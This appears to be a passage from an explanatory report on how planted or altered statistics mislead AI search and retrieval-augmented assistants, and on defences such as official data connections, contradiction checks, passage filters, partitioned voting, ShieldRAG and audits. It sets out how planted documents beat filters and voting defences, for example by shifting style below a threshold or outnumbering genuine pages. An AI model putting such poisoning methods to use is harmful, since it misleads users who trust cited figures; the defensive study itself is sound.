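Luke Keller, the US Census Bureau's chief innovation officer, explained the need for this in early 2026: "a lot of our data reaches the public through indirect sources." The bureau has released a connection that covers part of its data, according to FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data*. Google introduced one for Data Commons, its collection of public statistics, in September 2025. It has run the service for free since February 2026, according to Moscoe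 (2026) in *Access public data insights faster*. India's statistics office launched a trial version that same month, according to the Press Information Bureau. The Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *MCP Servers* page offers access to more than 1,000 tables.

In a US government pilot, connecting ChatGPT and Gemini to the data raised their accuracy to 95% across two datasets, from zero on questions about federal spending and 2.1% on questions about local health estimates. In a demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4 could not find the share of adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, who slept too little in 2018. Once connected, it gave the figure with its confidence interval.

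The pilot is only indirect evidence about manipulation because it did not involve planted figures. It shows that models can find obscure official numbers they otherwise miss, which leaves fewer cases where a false number could be used instead. But 5% of the answers from connected models were still wrong, and a user would have little reason to doubt an error attributed to a government agency.

If Portugal's office offered such a connection, an assistant that used it would get the true 26% instead of an altered 62%. If the office had never run the survey, the query would return nothing, and the assistant should say so. But it might search the web instead and find the chatbot company's page. Whoever builds the assistant has to instruct it to answer "no official figure" rather than give an unofficial one.

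Most people will not set up a connection themselves. Google's requires a free access key and a change to a configuration file. A developer can do this easily, but a consultant in a hurry probably won't. Users also have to trust whoever runs the connection, because an outsider could offer one under an official-sounding name. Prem Ramaswami, who heads Data Commons, argues in OECD's *Making good data easier to find and use with Google's Prem Ramaswami* (2026) that AI systems need data that people can audit and reproduce. If an answer includes the table's name and the query, the user can repeat the lookup.

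### Source reputation and search rank

Many questions have no official table, so the system has to choose among web pages. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) bases a defence on search rankings, which reflect over two decades of work against spam. A language model first answers the question from each page separately. A second model compares the answers in pairs and marks contradictions. The system then keeps the largest set of pages that do not contradict one another, using search rank to break ties.

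Suppose the pages ranked 1, 2 and 3 give 26%, while pages 4 and 5 give 62%. The system keeps the larger set, the first three pages, and answers 26%. If pages 1 and 3 gave 26% and pages 2 and 4 gave 62%, the sets would be the same size, and the system would choose the one containing the top-ranked page. In such a tie, a manipulator whose page ranked first would get their figure chosen.

Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of keeping a planted page approaches zero as the number of pages grows, if at most a fifth of the pages are planted and the comparison model rarely errs. Their comparison model was right about 91% of the time on ordinary test pairs and 70% on deliberately difficult ones. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, since 20 pages form (20 × 19) ÷ 2 = 190 pairs.

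Researchers disagree about whether search rank deserves any weight. Xiang, Wu and colleagues gave it none in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) because manipulators can influence it. Evidence from 2026 supports some caution. One of the sites posing as local news briefly outranked Ballotpedia. Liu and colleagues also found that almost anyone can post on many of the websites that AI search often cites, so a site's reputation is weak evidence that a particular post on it is reliable.

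Comparing answers from different pages can go wrong with statistics. If one page correctly gives 20% for last year and another correctly gives 26% for this year, a careless comparison would treat them as contradictory. In a data void, the other pages give no figure, so nothing contradicts the 62%.

### Filtering suspect passages

Zhang and Stadie note that commercial passage filters, such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, check for hidden instructions, sensitive data or irrelevant text. A plain sentence with a false percentage contains none of these, so the filters may miss it.

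Zhang and Stadie's filter, which judged whether each passage was fabricated, removed 99.7% of invented articles but only 35% of altered ones, which they made by changing one fact in each of 46 genuine news reports. A filter that judges how a text reads has little to detect when everything except one number is real. The altered articles were less persuasive than the invented ones even without the filter, but they reversed 32% of opposing forecasts whether it was on or off.

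Published scores for filters may also overstate how well they work. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) examined 21 evaluations of defences against planted documents. In at least eight, the planted texts contained the exact question that the user would ask, which is an easy clue for a filter. In five others, the planted texts had a different giveaway, such as unusual length or repetition. When they removed the question from one well-known set of planted texts, the search still retrieved 93% of them, but the share that a filter called RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%.

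Kumar and Sahaym also found that a filter can rank documents well and still misclassify them. Suppose a filter blocks anything with a suspicion score above 0.5. Genuine pages score about 0.1 and planted ones about 0.9, so it works perfectly. If manipulators then change their style and planted pages score 0.4, the filter still ranks every planted page as more suspicious than every genuine one, but it blocks no planted pages. Something close to this happened to Kumar and Sahaym's own detector after a change to planted medical texts. It still scored a planted text higher than a genuine one about 95% of the time, but at its usual threshold it missed 98.6% of planted texts.

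Developers could lower the threshold, but the filter would then block more genuine pages. Anyone choosing a filter needs to know both its miss rate and its false-alarm rate at the setting they will use, and 12 of the 21 evaluations did not report the false-alarm rate.

### Separate answers from separate documents

Partitioned retrieval limits the effect of a planted document even if nobody detects it. In Xiang and colleagues' RobustRAG system, such a document can spoil only the answer from its own group of documents.

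Suppose the system puts each of ten documents in its own group, gets an answer from each group, and takes a vote. Four planted documents can spoil at most four answers. If the other six answers are all 26%, that figure wins by at least six votes to four, whatever the planted documents contain. Five planted documents can force a tie, and six can make the planted figure of 62% win.

The guarantee depends on agreement among the clean answers as well as on their number. If *a* is the number of clean votes for the leading answer, *b* the number for the next most common one and *m* the number of planted documents, the leading answer is safe when

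a − b > m

If each retrieved document gets one vote and the most common figure wins, six clean documents that agree will outvote four planted ones. If only four of the six clean documents give a figure, the vote can tie at four each, so the clean figure is no longer safe. In a data void, nine clean documents may contain no figure, and a single planted page then wins by one vote to none.

Voting suits multiple-choice questions. For written answers, Xiang and colleagues count the keywords in each separate answer, discard the rare ones and have the model write a final answer from the rest. Under their default settings, a keyword is kept if it appears in two of ten answers. Two planted documents could therefore get the false 62 included with the true 26 among the keywords given to the model, so the "six beats four" example does not directly apply to written answers.

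Xiang and colleagues proved that, with one planted document among ten, 69–71% of the system's answers to multiple-choice questions were certain to stay correct, as were 26–38% of its short written answers. This held even if the manipulator knew everything about the system, but the guarantee disappeared when half of the documents were planted. The system did better against the attacks they tried, which succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with over 90% in the worst cases without the defence. With the defence, the system took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long to answer.

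Later tests have been less encouraging. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared 13 attacks with seven defences and found that none of the defences gave robust protection. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, mixed three kinds of planted text and tested several defences on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that read five documents at a time. These are their results on 100 general-knowledge questions:

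| Defence | Correct answers with nothing planted | False answers, 1 planted document | 3 planted | 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 22% | 41% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | 56% | 15% | 40% | 58% |
| TrustRAG | 76% | 3% | 7% | 13% |
| ShieldRAG | 87% | 3% | 5% | 5% |

RobustRAG did poorly partly because planted documents soon outnumbered genuine ones, a case its guarantee does not cover. TrustRAG removes clusters of suspiciously similar documents and checks the rest against what the model learned in training. ShieldRAG drafts an answer from each document, then searches again for evidence about each draft, excluding the documents that produced the drafts. It also uses what the model learned in training.

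That last step depends on the model's memory. The same Llama model answered 81% of these questions correctly with no documents, so it often had the true answer in memory. When the researchers removed that step, ShieldRAG's false answers with five planted documents rose from 5% to 14%. No model has the number of small Portuguese firms that use chatbots in memory, so ShieldRAG would probably protect the consultant from an invented statistic less well than the table suggests. The tests also stopped at five planted documents per question, and a larger campaign might fill the results of the second search as well.

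Copies are a problem for any method that counts documents. In Zhang and Stadie's partitioned system, four versions of one false story reversed 38% of opposing forecasts, compared with 15% for a single version. A better system would group all pages that rely on the same survey or have the same owner, so that StateGlobe, the bank's note and the trade association's report would count as one source. To do this, the system would have to work out where each page got its number, which citation laundering hides.

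Developers can also make a system resistant to manipulation by having it refuse to answer. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which calculates a limit on how far planted text can shift an answer's meaning, therefore requires a defence to keep a minimum level of accuracy. That rule is sensible for questions with known answers, but refusal is the accurate response when asked for a figure that nobody has measured.

### Checks on the finished answer

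After a model writes an answer, a program can check whether each cited page supports the sentence beside it. The program gives a second model the passage and the sentence, and asks whether the passage implies the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. These checks are useful because AI search often cites pages that do not support its statements, as several studies listed by Liu and colleagues found. The checks can catch a hallucinated number, a wrong year, or a figure for Spain that the model has attributed to Portugal.

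The check would approve the consultant's 62% because the chatbot company's page gives the same number, even though it would not have compared that number with a survey of Portuguese firms.

Suppose 90% of the figures on cited pages are true and the model copies 95% of them faithfully. If copying errors never happen to correct a false figure, the share of true figures in the answers is

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, or 85.5%

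A perfect citation check would raise the share of true figures to 90% but no higher, because it removes only copying errors. In a data void where 40% of the figures on pages are true, it could not raise the share above 40%. It might do harm there if users took a "citation verified" label to mean that someone had verified the number.

A warning that an answer rests on one source addresses the problem more directly, provided that the system counts separate measurements instead of the pages that repeat them. But many sound statistics also come from a single source, such as a country's official unemployment rate. If 700 of every 1,000 statistical answers rested on one measurement and 20 of those 700 were planted, only one warning in 35 would concern a planted figure, and users would soon ignore the warnings.

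Describing the source would help more. A note such as "The only figure I found comes from a company that sells chatbots, and its page describes no survey" would give the consultant a specific reason to doubt the 62%. "Official estimate from the national statistical office" would show her that a single source is normal. Li and Aral's experiment suggests that people respond to warnings attached to particular statements, and a specific warning should reduce trust in sound answers less than a general one.

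The answer could also show when the data was collected, from how many firms and by what method. A missing method is itself a reason for caution. Fabricators can invent these details too, as Wan and colleagues' experiment showed, but readers can check them, for example by asking a named polling company whether it ran the survey. These details make the answer longer, and the AI company has to accept that some users would prefer just the number.

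### Audits, platform rules and the law

Outside audits can find manipulated answers that a company has missed. They usually cover known falsehoods, so they rarely reveal a figure that nobody suspects. Asking each question once is also unreliable, because answers vary. If a planted figure appears in 10% of answers, one attempt will miss it nine times out of ten, while 20 independent attempts will find it at least once with a probability of

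1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88%

Statistical agencies are well placed to run such audits because they know the right answers. FedScoop reports that the US Commerce Department is working with the National Science Foundation and others on a way to measure how accurately language models answer questions about federal data.

Users who find a false figure can report it to the AI company, the website that published it and the organisation it is attributed to. A useful report includes the question, the date, the full answer and a copy of the cited page, saved because the page may soon disappear. Even if a page is removed after a report, copies of it may remain online.

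Search engines' spam rules can apply to whole sites. Google prohibits publishing large numbers of pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether a person or a machine wrote them. These rules apply only to Google's products, so ChatGPT could keep opening StateGlobe's pages after Google had largely dropped them. Spam rules also target patterns of publishing, so one false number on an ordinary company's website is unlikely to break them.

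Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning (attempts to manipulate training data) and inputs designed to make a model err. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. A chatbot that answers a consultant's question about small firms is not normally high-risk, so the article gives the consultant little protection.

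The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk AI systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies need to check the amended timetable before relying on the original date.

Separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, and those with the most capable models must also assess systemic risks, protect the models against attack and report serious incidents. A wrong percentage on a slide is far too minor to count as a serious incident. The Act also requires labels on some AI-generated content, and IPTC suggests that Content Credentials can help with this. A label shows how a text was made, so it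 would not expose a false figure that a person typed.

Laws against misleading advertising may apply to a company that invents a survey statistic to sell its product. But to enforce them, an authority first has to learn that the survey never took place, and the people who relied on the figure may never find out.

### Tracing a figure to whoever measured it

The consultant can do much of this checking herself, and for an important figure it is worth the few minutes.

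1. Write down exactly what the figure claims: 62% of which firms, where, in what year, and using what kind of chatbot.
2. Open the cited page and find the number. If it isn't there, the AI may have hallucinated it or cited the wrong page.
3. Find out who measured it. Follow each reference back until you reach a survey, a dataset or an administrative record. If the trail ends at a page that describes no measurement, treat the figure as unsupported, however many respectable organisations have repeated it.
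4. Go to the measuring organisation's website independently, not through the link in the answer. Compare the number with the original table, including its date, definitions and sample. If an AI agent calculated the result, ask which file it used and compare that file with the original.
5. Look for a second measurement. Another article that quotes the same survey does not count.

In the invented case, she traces the figure at step 3 to the website of a company that sells chatbots and finds no source beyond it. In the altered case, she finds the office's table at step 4, which gives the figure as 26%. If she cannot find a measurement, she can leave the number out or tell her audience that a chatbot company claims 62% and has published no survey to support it.
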